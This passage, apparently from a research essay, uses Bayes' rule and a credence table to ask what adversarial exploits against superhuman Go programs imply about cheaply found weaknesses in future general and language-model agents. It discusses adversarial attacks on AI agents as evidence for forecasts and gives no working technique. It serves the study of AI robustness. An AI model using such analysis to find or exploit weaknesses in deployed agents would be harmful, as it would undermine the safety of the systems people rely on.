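| Explanation | Credence before | Chance of that result if the explanation is true | Credence after | Chance of a cheaply found weakness in future general agents |
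|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 50% | 10% | 11% | 50% |
| Self-play | 20% | 80% | 37% | 60% |
| A predictive rule that an attacker can make fail | 25% | 80% | 46% | 90% |
| Interference | 5% | 50% | 6% | 80% |

By Bayes' rule, each new credence is proportional to the old one times the chance of the result. The forecast is the average of the last column, weighted by credence. Before the transformer test it is

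$$0.50(0.5)+0.20(0.6)+0.25(0.9)+0.05(0.8)\approx 64\%,$$

and afterward it is about 74%. The test involved no general agent, but it raises the forecast because it shifts belief from an explanation that doesn't carry over to ones that do.

Suppose researchers trained a Go program against a varied population of opponents and no new adversary could beat it. If that result raised the credence in the self-play explanation to 80% and left 5% for convolution, 10% for predictive rules and 5% for interference, the forecast would fall back to about 64%.

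The favorable-case argument can be put in the same terms without any mechanism. Suppose there is a 50% chance that robustness is hard for neural networks in general, and that if it is, an exploit in Go is 95% likely. Someone who considers Go favorable might give an exploit only a 20% chance if robustness is not generally hard. The exploit then raises the 50% to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.20}\approx 83\%.$$

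Someone who thinks Go programs are unusually fragile might replace the 20% with 80%, and would end up at only 54%. People's opinions did differ about this much. One of the Go researchers recalls that, before the project, about half the people who commented thought such a weakness extremely unlikely, and the other half thought it obvious. The result should have moved the first group a lot and the second hardly at all. This update and the earlier one rest largely on the same experiments, so they can't be added together as if they were independent.

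These calculations matter only for agents that nobody has managed to attack yet. For current language-model agents, successful attacks are much stronger evidence than anything from Go. The calculations also apply only to the second conclusion. For the first, every number in the last column would be close to zero, because language-model agents have neither KataGo's architecture nor its task. The third conclusion would require data on how the effort needed to find an exploit changes from one generation of agents to the next when attackers adapt to each one.
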